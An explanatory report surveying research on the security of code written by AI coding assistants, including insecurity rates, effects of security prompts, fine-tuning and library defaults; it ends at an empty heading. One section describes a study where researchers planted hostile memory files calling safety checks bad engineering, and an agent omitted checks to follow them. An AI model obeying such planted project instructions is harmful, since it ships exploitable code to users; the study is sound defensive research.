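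Stronger restrictions don't necessarily solve the problem. Ruohonen reports a warning from earlier research that when designers simplify a security tool by removing choices, programmers may make new mistakes as they work around it. In another study, developers introduced vulnerabilities by disabling security measures imposed on them. Developers have both a reason and the skills to remove a secure default that stops their program from running, and they are less likely to remove one they barely notice.

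This evidence supports the two conditions but doesn't prove them. No password experiment in the series compared a framework that hashed by default with one that didn't, because Naiakshina and colleagues had found none that did. They describe building one as an open research problem. The best test would give developers the same task and secure method, and vary only whether the method was already in use when they started.

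If developers keep a default, its maker must keep it up to date. When Provos and Mazières introduced bcrypt, they proposed a cost factor of 6 for ordinary users. By the time of the Bonn experiments, researchers commonly used a cost factor of 12, which takes 64 times as much work. A developer who accepts the supplied cost factor without looking at it will get good protection only if the default is current.

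## Where an assistant's security defaults are set

A developer who tells an assistant only to "build a login page" leaves the security decisions to other people. The company that trained the model made some of them months earlier. The maker of the tool, the developer's colleagues and the people who wrote outside libraries made others. An automatic scan may change the result afterwards.

Morkonda, Selim and Assal (2026), in *Security of LLM-generated Code*, gave seven assistants the same description of a login page on which users could change their email address. The description mentioned passwords but not how to store them. Perplexity's code compared the typed password with one stored as plain text, while Amazon CodeWhisperer's compared it with a stored hash. Because the description was the same, the difference came from the tools or from chance.

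### Six layers behind one request

| Layer | Who sets it | Who can change it | Whether the developer sees it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | The company that built the model | That company, or a customer who fine-tunes the model | Only through the code it leads to |
| The tool's built-in instructions | The maker of the tool | Mainly the maker | Usually not |
| Project memory file | The team | Anyone who can edit the project | Yes, on opening the file |
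| The request | The developer | The developer | Yes |
| Existing code and libraries | Earlier developers and the libraries' authors | The developer or the agent | Partly, because a library's default leaves no line in the code |
| Automatic scan | The maker of the tool or the team | For Copilot's cloud agent, a project administrator | Through any results it reports |

An assistant's built-in instructions, called the system prompt, accompany every request. In *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026) ran five models inside Claude Code with its default system prompt and never mentioned security. The share of tasks with code that both worked and was secure ranged from 16.4 per cent for Kimi-K3 to 25.1 per cent for Claude Fable 5. All five had the same instructions, so the gap must come mainly from the models. Wu and colleagues didn't run the models without the system prompt,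 so we can't tell whether it helped, but most of the code was insecure even with it.

A team can add its own requirements in a memory file. However, *PRECEPT* (2026) reports that agents often reintroduce a type of vulnerability they fixed in an earlier session, and that persistent context of this kind doesn't reliably prevent this.

The code already in a project also affects the security of what an agent writes. Wu and colleagues gave agents the same job at three sizes: filling in a missing function, writing a whole file, or rebuilding a larger part of the program. The agents completed fewer of the large jobs, but the share that was both working and secure was no lower than for single functions, and for some models it was higher. One possible reason is that an agent filling in a missing function follows the surrounding code and repeats the original, vulnerable design, while an agent building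 the whole part can choose its own checks.

GitHub's checks on its Copilot cloud agent examine the code itself, while Claude Code's auto mode examines the agent's actions. Even a scan of the code can miss a password stored as plain text. Morkonda and colleagues used CodeQL, one of GitHub's checks, to look for twelve types of weakness. It found no instances of six of them, including poorly protected passwords, so they used GPT-4o to look for those six. Soltanian Fard Jahromi, Tahir and colleagues (2026), in *On Fixing Insecure AI-Generated Code through Model Fine-Tuning and Prompting Strategies*, had to write their own program to catch some weaknesses that CodeQL missed in Go code. GitHub may have improved the queries since, but a clean scan doesn't mean that the page is secure.

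### How often unprompted code is insecure

In 2021, Hammond Pearce and colleagues gave GitHub Copilot programming tasks built around high-risk weaknesses and found that about 40 per cent of its suggestions were vulnerable. Soltanian Fard Jahromi and colleagues cite a repeat of that study that found around 27 per cent. They took ten Python scenarios from the repeat, translated them into three other languages, and gave them to five newer models, up to GPT-5. Most of the code had at least one weakness. JavaScript was worst, at 83 to 90 per cent depending on the model, and Go was best, at 40 to 59 per cent.

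Part of that increase comes from how they counted. They recorded every weakness they found in a sample, including placeholder database passwords such as "yourpassword", which a developer would have to replace anyway. Counting only the weakness each scenario was designed to provoke would give a lower rate.

Morkonda and colleagues gave each of seven assistants 81 descriptions of Python programs and checked the resulting code for twelve types of weakness. The paper is from 2026, but the assistants it tested date from about 2024 and include Claude 3 and GPT-4o. The descriptions written to test password storage mentioned hashing, so not all of the code shows what the assistants do unprompted. Even so, the team found 210 cases of poorly protected credentials, most involving plain-text passwords. Many programs that hashed passwords left out the salt unless the description asked for one. None used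 MD5, but many used SHA-256, which is also too fast to hash passwords safely.

Several tests cover more recent models. *Broken by Default* (2026) gave seven models 500 prompts each, although most were old or small by the time it appeared. *From Retrieved Evidence to Security Outcomes* (2026) asked GPT-5.5 for Java programs that needed security functions, such as encryption. *Activating Latent Security Knowledge through LLM-Guided Risk Analysis for Secure Code Generation* (2026) measured how often recent frontier models wrote safe code with and without being asked to. Veracode's *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* (2026) tested 11 new models on 80 tasks, but Veracode sells security testing, so it has an interest in the results.

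Wu and colleagues ran the most demanding of these tests. They took 150 real vulnerabilities, removed the affected code from each project, and had an agent rewrite it from a description of what the code should do. Hidden tests then checked whether the new code worked and attacked the running program to see whether the old vulnerability had returned. The six agents produced working code for 73.6 to 91.3 per cent of the tasks. Some of the researchers belong to Alibaba's Qwen team, and a Qwen model helped write the tasks and was among those tested, but it ranked in the middle.

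| Source | What it tested | Share of code that was insecure |
|---|---|---|
| Pearce and colleagues | GitHub Copilot in 2021 | About 40% |
| Morkonda and colleagues | Seven tools from about 2024 | 73–90%, depending on the tool |
| *Broken by Default* | Seven mostly older or smaller models | 48–62%, depending on the model |
| Soltanian Fard Jahromi and colleagues | Five models, up to GPT-5 | 40–90%, depending on model and language |
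| Veracode | Models up to GPT-5.5 | 44% on average, 32% for the best |
| *From Retrieved Evidence to Security Outcomes* | GPT-5.5 writing Java security code | 37% of valid programs |
| *Activating Latent Security Knowledge* | Recent frontier models | 78% on average |
| Wu and colleagues | GPT-5.6-Sol in Codex | 72% of working code |

The last figure follows from two others. GPT-5.6-Sol wrote working code for 89.1 per cent of the tasks, and code that was both working and secure for 24.7 per cent.

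These rates are not comparable with one another. Nor do they estimate how much of an assistant's everyday output is insecure, because the researchers chose tasks that are easy to get wrong. Wu and colleagues, for example, based each task on a vulnerability that a real program once had. The secure share of all an assistant's output (*w* in the earlier formula) is probably higher than these tests imply, since many requests give little opportunity for a serious weakness. But the tests show that current models still often write insecure code when nobody mentions security. Veracode's average pass rate has risen only from 55 to 56 per cent since its first report.

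Human developers make the same mistakes. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of this research, describes a study by Asare and colleagues that gave Copilot situations in which people had introduced vulnerabilities. Copilot reproduced the vulnerable code more often than the fix, but less consistently than a human developer would. None of the 20 Bonn students who received no security request stored passwords securely. We therefore can't tell from a high rate of insecure output whether using an assistant makes a project less secure.

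### What assistants get right without being asked

The averages hide large differences between types of weakness. In Veracode's tests, models passed 87 per cent of the tasks on cryptographic algorithms and 83 per cent of those on SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a form. They passed only 15 per cent of the tasks on cross-site scripting, in which an attacker gets a page to run malicious code in another user's browser.

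Wu and colleagues found a similar split and offered an explanation. Agents did best on memory safety, where 34 per cent of attempts produced code that was both working and secure. The defence there is usually a check next to the line that needs it, which careful programmers write anyway. Agents almost never succeeded when the defence depended on a policy that the request didn't state, such as which data a page may reveal (0.7 per cent) or which addresses a server may contact (2.4 per cent).

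A login page needs both kinds of defence. Soltanian Fard Jahromi and colleagues reproduce one that GPT-4.1 wrote in JavaScript. It fetches the user's salt, runs 10,000 rounds of PBKDF2, a deliberately slow hashing method, and compares the result with the stored hash. This is far better than plain text or MD5, and 10,000 rounds was the minimum that NIST recommended at the time of one of the Bonn experiments. But the code doesn't limit how many passwords a visitor can try, and it contains the database password. A developer who checked only the hashing would probably conclude that the assistant had handled security well.

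### How training changes the code

A language model learns to predict text from a very large collection of examples, including public code. If most login pages in that collection use a fast hash, the model is likely to use one too when the request doesn't specify a hash. Developers then get the choices that the programmers who wrote the examples usually made. Wu and colleagues' security experts examined 120 failed attempts and found that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol often reproduced memorized code from the original project, including the vulnerability.

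Later training can change these habits or leave them intact. Companies often reward a model during training when its code passes tests. The plain-text, MD5 and bcrypt versions of the sign-up page all work, so all three would pass a login test and earn the same reward. Wu and colleagues suggest that this emphasis on passing tests may explain why agents write secure code mainly as a by-product of writing good code.

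Fine-tuning, which continues a model's training on a small set of chosen examples, is a more direct method. If the examples pair ordinary requests with secure code, the model becomes more likely to write secure code even when a request doesn't mention security, so fine-tuning changes the default. Jingxuan He and Martin Vechev published an early version of this idea, SVEN, in 2023. It used curated code changes to train a small add-on that steered the model's output towards secure code, leaving the model itself unchanged. Soltanian Fard Jahromi and colleagues report that SafeCoder, a later method from the same research group, improved the security of generated code by about 30 per cent. Other researchers have since tried synthetic examples of common weaknesses, or rewards for secure code.

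Soltanian Fard Jahromi and colleagues compared fine-tuning with three ways of changing the prompt. They fine-tuned four models separately for each programming language, using 54 secure examples each time. Meta prompting was the best of the prompting methods. The researchers asked a model to write instructions for producing secure code, then added those instructions to each task. Fine-tuning reduced the number of samples with a weakness by 63 to 68 per cent, depending on the model, and meta prompting by 40 to 54 per cent. The paper's headline figure for fine-tuning, a reduction of about 80 per cent, is for a score that also accounts for the severity of the weaknesses.

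The researchers also checked whether the code still worked, using tests that another model wrote. The table shows their results averaged across the four models they fine-tuned.

| Language | Fewer samples with a weakness: fine-tuning | Fewer samples with a weakness: meta prompting | Tests passed: original | Tests passed: fine-tuning | Tests passed: meta prompting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 80% | 73% | 92% | 90% | 89% |
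| Java | 41% | 20% | 90% | 94% | 91% |
| JavaScript | 51% | 25% | 95% | 85% | 83% |
| Go | 87% | 64% | 86% | 71% | 69% |

In Python, fine-tuning and meta prompting both removed most of the weaknesses with very little loss of working code. In Go, security improved, but the share of tests passed fell by about 15 percentage points. In JavaScript, it fell by about 10. Both methods caused these drops, which were slightly larger with meta prompting. Drops like these give developers a reason to remove the secure default.

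The comparison is too favourable to fine-tuning because the 54 training examples were secure solutions to the same ten scenarios the researchers used in the test. A model could do well by learning those answers without getting any better at pages it had never seen. The study shows that training can replace a model's usual answer to a particular request, but a company that wants a generally safer default needs evidence from new tasks.

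Fixes can also introduce new weaknesses. Models sometimes checked users' input with a search pattern so inefficient that an attacker could use it to overload the server. Fine-tuning added a new weakness without fully removing the old ones in about 5 per cent of cases, compared with 11 to 14 per cent for the prompting methods.

Most developers can't change a model's defaults themselves, because fine-tuning takes examples, money and access to the model. OpenAI still didn't offer it for GPT-5 when Soltanian Fard Jahromi and colleagues last checked in November 2026. They can change the request far more easily. In *Activating Latent Security Knowledge*, asking for secure code raised the average share of safe code from 21.8 to 84.3 per cent, so the models had much of the necessary knowledge but didn't use it by default.

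### When the agent meets a library's default

An agent that builds a login page will normally use libraries, each with its own defaults. One of Wu and colleagues' tasks was to rebuild a feature that imports files in YAML, a text format for data. Kimi-K3 read eleven other files in the project, wrote 207 lines of code and ran 33 checks of its own. Its code called the standard loading function of SnakeYAML, a Java library, with no further settings. The code passed all 14 hidden functional tests but failed all four security tests, because by default the library let an uploaded file specify which kinds of object the program should create. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol selected the library's safe option and passed both sets of tests.

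The unsafe choice is hard to see in a case like this because Kimi-K3's code omits the word that would have turned protection on, rather than including a line that turns it off. A reviewer would need to know the library to notice the omission.

An assistant's code can also override a secure default. Flask, a Python framework for websites, has a debug mode that helps programmers find errors but can let an attacker run commands on the server. It is off by default. In Morkonda and colleagues' study, the assistants' code turned it on so often that this setting accounts for about a quarter of the 995 vulnerabilities they found. Code from Amazon's CodeWhisperer never turned it on. The researchers think Amazon probably designed the tool that way, but a user couldn't tell whether the cause was training, a hidden instruction or a filter on the output.

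In the SnakeYAML case, a model accepted an unsafe default, while in the Flask case, models overrode a safe one. Researchers have borrowed experiments from behavioural economics to test whether models tend to accept defaults. In *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents*, Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2026) sent 3,600 agents, running on six models including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, to a simulated online grocery. Each agent had to buy six items and chose between two products for each. In some versions of the shop, one product was already selected when the page opened.

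The researchers preselected each product for half of the agents, so a preference for one brand of pasta couldn't produce the result. Without a default, agents chose the target product about 50 per cent of the time. With the model's step-by-step reasoning turned off, they chose a product on average 92 per cent of the time when it was preselected and 8 per cent when its rival was, a default effect of 84 percentage points. With reasoning set to high, they chose the preselected product 86 per cent of the time, and the effect was still 72 points.

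People are also susceptible to defaults. An earlier paper, *LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges* (Cherep, Maes and Singh, 2025), compared models with people in a game about choosing between baskets of hidden prizes. People took the default basket 88 per cent of the time. GPT-4o, o3-Mini and Claude 3 Haiku took it essentially every time, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro were close to the human rate. Taking the default was often sensible, because it was usually a good basket and players had to pay to inspect the others. Both people and models earned more when there was a default, but most of the models also accepted it readily when another basket was better.

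Neither experiment involved code, and a library's default differs from a product already in the basket. The shopping agents could see both products side by side, but an agent calling a library may see no mention of the safer option, which should make it more likely to keep the default. However, a model may have learned in training that a particular default is dangerous, as Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol apparently had with SnakeYAML, whereas it has no such reason to reject a product in the basket.

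More reasoning may not protect an agent from other influences in how options are presented. In some of the simulated shops, Halimeh and colleagues labelled one product as having the highest customer satisfaction. Agents chose that product 96 per cent of the time without reasoning and 98 per cent with reasoning. If agents respond to a library's documentation in the same way, a sentence recommending one option could affect their code as much as the default does. The Bonn students followed such a recommendation in Spring's guide when they chose bcrypt over scrypt.

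## Whether standing security instructions make generated code safer

Any team can add security instructions to the text its assistant reads. Researchers have found that the effect on the code ranges from a clear improvement to almost none. The gains seem largest when an agent builds a new application. The instructions also have side effects, including extra packages and code that rejects input the application should accept.

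Nearly all of these experiments put the security text in the request rather than in a project memory file, so the results are a reasonable guide to standing instructions but not a direct test of them. In a long session, text the agent read at the start may have less influence than text in the latest request.

### One hundred applications, with and without a security paragraph

The largest experiment, in *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings* (Andročec, 2026), used 100 specifications for web applications, from a page that greets visitors by name to platforms with several kinds of user. Two coding agents, Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5, each built every application twice, producing 400 applications in total. One request contained only the specification and a line asking for an application that runs. The other added a fixed paragraph of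 security requirements.

The paragraph's first instruction is that the agent follow the OWASP Top 10, a well-known list of serious security risks in web applications. It then requires specific measures, such as hashing passwords with bcrypt or Argon2, checking all user input, protecting session cookies, setting security headers (instructions to the visitor's browser) and keeping secrets out of the code.

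Andročec ran the same scanners on every application. Some analyzed the code, some checked each application's packages against lists of known vulnerabilities, and some sent requests to the running application.

| | Without the paragraph | With the paragraph |
|---|---|---|
| Findings per application, Claude Code | 20.15 | 13.18 |
| Findings per application, Codex | 20.04 | 13.84 |
| Serious findings in the applications' own code, total | 103 | 54 |
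| Serious warnings about packages, total | 198 | 344 |
| Packages declared per application, Claude Code | 3.2 | 6.3 |
| Packages declared per application, Codex | 3.0 | 6.5 |

The main result is that adding the paragraph reduced findings per application by 35 per cent, a rate ratio of 0.65. Andročec estimated this with a statistical model that adjusts for the programming language and the complexity of the application. The 95 per cent interval runs from 0.60 to 0.71, so an application that would have had 20 findings without the paragraph would be expected to have between 12 and 14 with it. Strictly, 0.65 is the figure for Claude Code, because of the way the model handles the two agents. The figure for Codex was 0.69, and chance could explain the difference.

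The paragraph took little effort to add, but it made the agents work longer. Claude Code's median time per application rose from 180 to 350 seconds, and Codex's from 129 to 168.

### Findings and weaknesses

A scanner reports a finding when something matches a pattern it looks for. Andročec set aside 832 of the 7,553 findings as likely by-products of the test set-up, but did not confirm that an attacker could exploit any of the remaining 6,721. The scanners labelled about 61 per cent of these "low" or "informational". The total gives a missing header on the greeting page the same weight as a vulnerability in a login system. Scanners also miss real weaknesses. In an earlier test, CodeQL found none of the badly protected passwords.

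Most of the improvement was in missing headers, cookie settings and error messages that reveal too much. The instruction paragraph mentions all of these, and scanners detect them easily, so it may have reduced the number of findings more than it reduced the risk of a successful attack.

Serious findings in the applications' own code fell from about one for every two applications without the paragraph to about one for every four with it. This fall is more persuasive because the findings came from tools that analyze the code rather than from checks for missing headers, although nobody confirmed these findings either.

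None of these figures measures *w*, the share of an assistant's output that is secure. An application whose findings drop from 20 to 13 could be either insecure or harmless both times.

The paragraph also made the request longer and led the agents to build more. Andročec points out that the experiment can't separate the effect of the security wording from that of these changes. Testing a paragraph of the same length on another subject would help separate them.

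### The packages that came with the instruction

Some of the additional packages were unnecessary. Twenty of the specifications for Node.js, which runs JavaScript on a server, described applications without users or accounts. The agents still added a login or session package to 36 of 38 comparable applications when the request included the security paragraph, and to 17 of 38 when it did not. They apparently interpreted the instruction to make session cookies secure as an instruction to add sessions.

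Serious warnings about packages rose from 198 to 344, partly because of the recommended way to store passwords. The Node.js package bcrypt depends on a chain of build tools, some with known vulnerabilities. Two database packages, connect-sqlite3 and sqlite3, have the same problem. These three packages account for all 220 serious warnings that appeared only in the versions with the paragraph. An instruction can therefore make a sign-up page store passwords with a slow, salted hash while adding several security warnings to the project that a developer won't see by reading only the generated code.

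Andročec asked whether the agents had chosen worse packages or simply more of them. The calculation used 86 pairs of Node.js applications. On average, an application without the paragraph declared 4.49 packages and had 2.19 serious warnings, while one with the paragraph declared 9.87 packages and had 3.93 warnings. Dividing warnings by packages gives

2.19 / 4.49 = 0.49 without the paragraph, and

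3.93 / 9.87 = 0.40 with it.

By this measure, warnings per package fell by 18 per cent. Averaging the rates for each application gives 0.37 in both cases. On this evidence, the agents chose more packages, but not riskier ones.

This adjustment doesn't remove the extra warnings, so the team that owns the application still has about four to deal with instead of two. How much they matter depends on whether an attacker can reach the vulnerable code, which the experiment didn't test. The package comparison also covers only part of the sample, because the scanner for Python packages gave no severity ratings and Andročec didn't check PHP packages.

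An instruction that names specific packages might avoid the problem. Among the Node.js applications built with the security paragraph, 12 used only packages that do the same jobs without the build tools, such as bcryptjs in place of bcrypt. None of the 12 had a serious package warning, while the 67 that used at least one of the three problem packages averaged 5.1. This comparison is only suggestive, because Andročec drew up the lists of packages after seeing the results and Claude Code had built 11 of the 12 applications. A new experiment could test such an instruction.

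### A single word or a page of requirements

In *The Illusion of Secure LLM Code*, Singh, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) varied how detailed the instruction was. They asked five assistants for a small website with registration and login pages: Google Antigravity with Gemini 3.1 Pro, Codex with GPT 5.3, the free version of the code editor Cursor, and GitHub Copilot, once with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and once with Sonnet 4.6.

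The basic request didn't mention security. Another version only added the word "secure", and a third added about a page of guidance from NIST's authentication standard. Finally, the researchers gave each assistant the guidance again and told it to list what its code lacked and fix it. The table shows how many of the five assistants included each protection.

| Protection | Basic request | "Secure" added | NIST guidance | Review against the guidance |
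|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locks an account after repeated failed logins | 0 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Logs users out after a period of inactivity | 0 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Hides the session cookie from scripts | 3 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Restricts when other sites can trigger the cookie | 1 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Keeps user input out of database commands | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Adding the word "secure" to the request made little difference, but detailed guidance made a large one. The assistants needed less guidance on password storage. Given the basic request, only Copilot with Sonnet 4.5 used a fast SHA hash, and it switched to the slow PBKDF2 when the request included "secure".

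The researchers drew much of their scoring list from the same standard they gave the assistants, so the table partly shows how well the assistants followed a checklist. But the guidance also led two assistants to add protection against forged requests, which it doesn't cover. The table covers only 20 applications, and another run could change individual results.

Developers can learn to write detailed requirements themselves. In *A Quasi-Experimental Developer Study of Security Training in LLM-Assisted Web Application Development*, Kharma, Sabbah and colleagues (2026) report that a training course that taught this to 12 developers using GPT-5.2 reduced weaknesses from 162 to 111.

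A general instruction can still help when the model is already able to make the fix. In *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage*, Mousavi, Islam and colleagues (2026) continued 38 saved conversations between developers and Copilot (running GPT-4o) with one more message, asking Copilot to review the code and improve it "based on security best practices". Copilot corrected 13 of 14 cases in which the code could use an outdated encryption protocol. It added 42 per cent of the missing checks that a certificate matches the server's name. It didn't fix several flaws in the design of a Google sign-in process, such as the lack of a value that ties each login to the user's session. Repairing that process means changing how several steps fit together, which is a larger change than adjusting one setting to choose a newer protocol.

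*Broken by Default* reports the weakest result. In part of that study, five models each wrote code for 50 requests, with and without an instruction to apply security best practices and guard against integer overflow (when a calculation's result is too large for the space reserved for it). The instruction reduced the number of vulnerable programs from 162 to 152 out of 250, or from 64.8 to 60.8 per cent.

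| Model | Vulnerable without the instruction | Vulnerable with the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 66% | 54% |
| GPT-4o | 66% | 58% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64% | 62% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 60% | 60% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 68% | 70% |

With 50 requests per model, a single program accounts for two percentage points, so most of these differences are tiny. Code for logins and encryption improved a little, but code that allocates memory hardly changed, even though the instruction had named the relevant mistake. When asked to review 89 of their own vulnerable programs, the models identified the problem in 70, so they could often detect weaknesses that they had failed to avoid while writing the code.

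The two researchers founded the company that makes the scanner they used, and the scanner flagged far more of the code than other tools did. The models were also old by 2026, so the four-point gain may be a poor estimate for current assistants.

### Secure code that fails its tests

A benchmark can avoid relying on scanners by attacking the finished program. In *BaxBench* (2025), a model has to build the server side of 28 applications in each of 14 programming frameworks, for a total of 392 tasks. The benchmark tests whether each program works and then tries to break into it. When it was introduced, the best model, OpenAI's o1, wrote working code for 62 per cent of the tasks. On average, Vero and colleagues could exploit about half of each model's working programs.

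The benchmark has three standard prompts. One doesn't mention security, one tells the model to follow security best practices, and one names the weaknesses that the tests check for. *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* (Farinha, 2026) gives the scores that the benchmark's leaderboard listed for Claude Opus 4.5 in October 2026. The last column of the table can be calculated from the other two.

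| Security text in the prompt | Code works | Code works and is secure | Secure share of working code |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86% | 56% | 65% |
| General reminder | 85% | 66% | 78% |
| Names the tested weaknesses | 81% | 69% | 85% |

In *BaxBench*, the general reminder raised the share of programs that both worked and were secure by 10 percentage points. Naming the exact weaknesses added less than 3 more, partly because fewer programs worked. Singh and colleagues found that the word "secure" did little, but the two studies measured different things. *BaxBench* tries common attacks, which a capable model can guard against. Singh and colleagues also looked for policies such as automatic logout, whose absence doesn't necessarily let anyone break in directly.

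Farinha also tested a tool that selects requirements for each task from a security manual and gives them to the model before it writes code. In one experiment, Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.7 wrote programs for 59 Python tasks. With the tool, the share that passed every security test rose from 44 to 78 per cent, but the share that passed every functional test fell from 42 to 34 per cent. The number that passed both sets of tests rose from 12 to 18, a gain that could be due to chance. Farinha wrote the manual and built the tool, and had used 33 of the 59 tasks in trial runs while adjusting the instructions.

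The same requirements made almost no difference to the combined score on *BaxBench*. With Claude Opus 4.5, the number of working programs fell from 26 to 21 out of 28, while the number that both worked and resisted attack rose from 17 to 18. Farinha examined the six programs that stopped working and found that four were stricter than the task required. One accepted only passwords of at least eight characters, while the test logged in with "pass1". Another would not start because the secret key the benchmark supplied was too short.

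A test that requires a site to accept "pass1" is arguably a bad test. Farinha replaced such values with ones that meet published standards and retested the programs that Opus 4.7 had written in one framework. With the security requirements, 20 of 28 programs were working and secure, compared with 17 without them. However, Farinha chose the new values after seeing the original results. Real projects can also contain short passwords and old keys, and a team has good reason to delete an instruction that locks out existing customers.

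Choosing security requirements for each task may work better than giving the same instructions for every task. *Activating Latent Security Knowledge through LLM-Guided Risk Analysis for Secure Code Generation* reports that warnings about a task's particular risks produced a better balance of security and working code on *BaxBench* than general instructions did, although slightly fewer programs worked.

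### Adding a feature to an existing program

Developers often ask agents to change existing programs. *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces SusVibes, a benchmark of 186 such requests in open-source Python projects that average 236,000 lines of code. Each request is for a feature that a programmer originally wrote insecurely and somebody later fixed. The researchers removed the feature and asked an agent to write it again.

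In one task, taken from the web framework Django, the agent had to write the function that checks a password. Its version worked, but it returned immediately when an account had no usable password, whereas the secure version takes about the same time in every case. An attacker could use the timing difference to discover which usernames exist. Hashing the passwords correctly doesn't prevent this. The agent has to consider how the new function affects the rest of the login process.

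All the agents in the study received a general reminder to consider security, so the results show what more specific advice adds. The researchers tested this with SWE-agent running Claude 4 Sonnet. In one version, the agent first chose the likely weaknesses from a list. In another, the researchers told it which weakness the task involved.

| Advice | Code works | Code works and is secure |
|---|---|---|
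| General reminder only | 57.0% | 11.8% |
| Agent chooses likely weaknesses first | 50.0% | 14.5% |
| Researchers name the weakness | 55.4% | 15.1% |

Naming the weakness increased the number of working and secure solutions from 22 to 28 out of 186. When agents chose the weaknesses themselves, they picked about seven types per task. Usually only one type was relevant, and they often missed it. Some insecure solutions became secure, but some secure solutions stopped working.

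Newer models score higher on these tasks, though still not well. Endor Labs, which sells a security product for coding agents, runs a public leaderboard, the *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark*, using an earlier, 200-task version of SusVibes. By June 2026, the best result was from Cursor with GPT-5.5, whose code worked in 84.9 per cent of cases and both worked and was secure in 24.0 per cent. According to Uvik, Cursor with Claude Fable 5 had reached 29.0 per cent by August. These scores aren't directly comparable with those of Zhao and colleagues. SWE-agent with Claude 4 Sonnet, for example, scored 11.8 per cent in their study and 7.8 per cent on the leaderboard. The leaderboard doesn't compare results with and without a security instruction, but it does show that even strong agents have much room for improvement.

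### Memory files that discouraged safety checks

Santos de Moura, Güler and Noller (2026), in *Security Impact of Coding Agent's Memory Files*, tested memory files directly, but with harmful advice, to study what an attacker could achieve by planting such a file in a project. In the files, they described safety checks as bad engineering and told the agent to trust the data it received. They worded one version as a recommendation and another more forcefully, calling each redundant check "a betrayal of the architecture".

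The researchers tested two coding agents, Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 5.5 and OpenCode with either Qwen 3.8 27B or DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Each agent had to fill in missing code in 36 places across existing C and C++ projects. The researchers then ran the completed code on an input that had crashed the original vulnerable program.

Compared with having no memory file, the harmful files changed the share of secure code by between −8 and +6 percentage points, and four of the six changes were increases. Code written with and without the file differed in security in only 30 of 204 comparisons. The version written with the file was the secure one in 15 of these and the version written without it in the other 15, which is consistent with random variation between runs.

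The experiment was too small to show that memory files have no effect. Each agent attempted each task only once under each condition, and the researchers calculate that a change of fewer than six of the 36 tasks could be due to chance. A file could therefore shift the result by five tasks, or almost 14 percentage points, without the experiment detecting it. None of the files encouraged safety checks, so the study also doesn't show whether such an instruction would work.

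The files seem to have affected security in some cases. In one, Claude Code wrote that it had left out certain checks to follow the project's CLAUDE.md, and warned that bad input could still cause a crash. Its code was insecure, while the version written without the file was secure. Claude Code mentioned the file in about two-thirds of its final messages, but the other two models rarely did. Recognising the advice as hostile didn't reliably make the code safer. In the 18 sessions where the model described the file as an attack in its reasoning, the code was less secure than the version written without the file in three and more secure in two.

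### New applications and existing code

Andročec suggests that security instructions help most when an agent builds an application from scratch. A new application has no headers, cookie settings or password package until the agent chooses them, and the instruction can influence each choice. In an existing project, somebody has usually made those choices already, and the remaining mistakes tend to concern how a new feature interacts with the rest of the program, as in the Django example.

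Andročec's own data offer some support. The instruction paragraph reduced findings by about 37 and 41 per cent in the two simplest groups of applications, but by 30 and 26 per cent in the two most complex. Headers and cookies need configuring only once in an application of any size, so problems with them make up a smaller share of the findings in larger applications. The differences between the groups could still be due to chance.

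*BaxBench* also fits, since a general security reminder clearly helped Claude Opus 4.5 when it built new programs. Singh and colleagues' results fit less well. Their assistants also started from scratch, with every setting open, but the word "secure" didn't get them to add most of the missing protections. An instruction apparently helps with an open choice only if it identifies that choice or the model recognises the choice without help.

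*Broken by Default* is harder to reconcile with the theory, because all of its code was new and the instruction barely helped. Many of its requests were for single functions, which have few settings to choose, but that may not explain the result, because Farinha's Python tasks were also short and the security gain there was large. One of the biggest improvements was in stopping users from opening files outside the intended folder, which depends on checking input rather than configuring an application. The number of these tests passed rose from 16 to 30 out of 34. Farinha used a much newer model and more specific requirements, and these may matter more than whether the code is new.

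The two studies of existing code are consistent with the theory but support it only weakly. Zhao and colleagues added advice to an existing reminder, so they may have missed part of the benefit. They also tested for one known weakness in each task, whereas Andročec counted everything the scanners reported. An instruction that corrected other faults would have improved Andročec's results but not theirs.

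Testing this directly would require giving the same model the same instruction for new applications and for changes to existing ones, and judging both by the same method. None of these studies did that, so the explanation is plausible but unproven.

### How much newer models leave to fix

A security instruction can help less if the model already writes secure code. Ong and Vikati (2026), in *The Security Decisions Claude Code and Codex Make*, asked Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6 and Codex with GPT-5.4 to build the same web application, without specifying how to secure it. They ran 33 exploit tests on the result. Amplifying, which published the research, reports that Claude Code met 84.7 per cent of the basic security requirements and Codex 83.3 per cent. Even a perfect instruction could raise those scores by only about 16 percentage points.

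The framework affected scores more than the agent did. Applications built with the Python framework FastAPI scored between 92 and 96 per cent, and those built with the JavaScript framework Next.js scored between 73 and 75 per cent. There were only 12 sessions, but a team that wants safer code might gain as much from choosing a different framework as from writing a security paragraph.

Recent models can still benefit from security instructions, since Andročec's experiment used Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Newer models may also make better use of a vague instruction. When Singh and colleagues added the word "secure" to their request, Copilot with Claude Sonnet 4.6 included account lockout, automatic logout and several security headers, while Copilot with Sonnet 4.5 included none of them.

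## Whether developers accept the code they are offered

An assistant that writes safer code helps users only if developers keep that code. The most direct test would randomly assign developers either an assistant that writes secure code unprompted or an ordinary one, and compare the code they kept. No published experiment seems to have done this. Researchers have mostly tested the opposite case, in which an assistant offers insecure code, or compared developers with and without an assistant. The claim that people who accept insecure code would accept secure code as readily is therefore an inference.

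### Assistants that recommended insecure code

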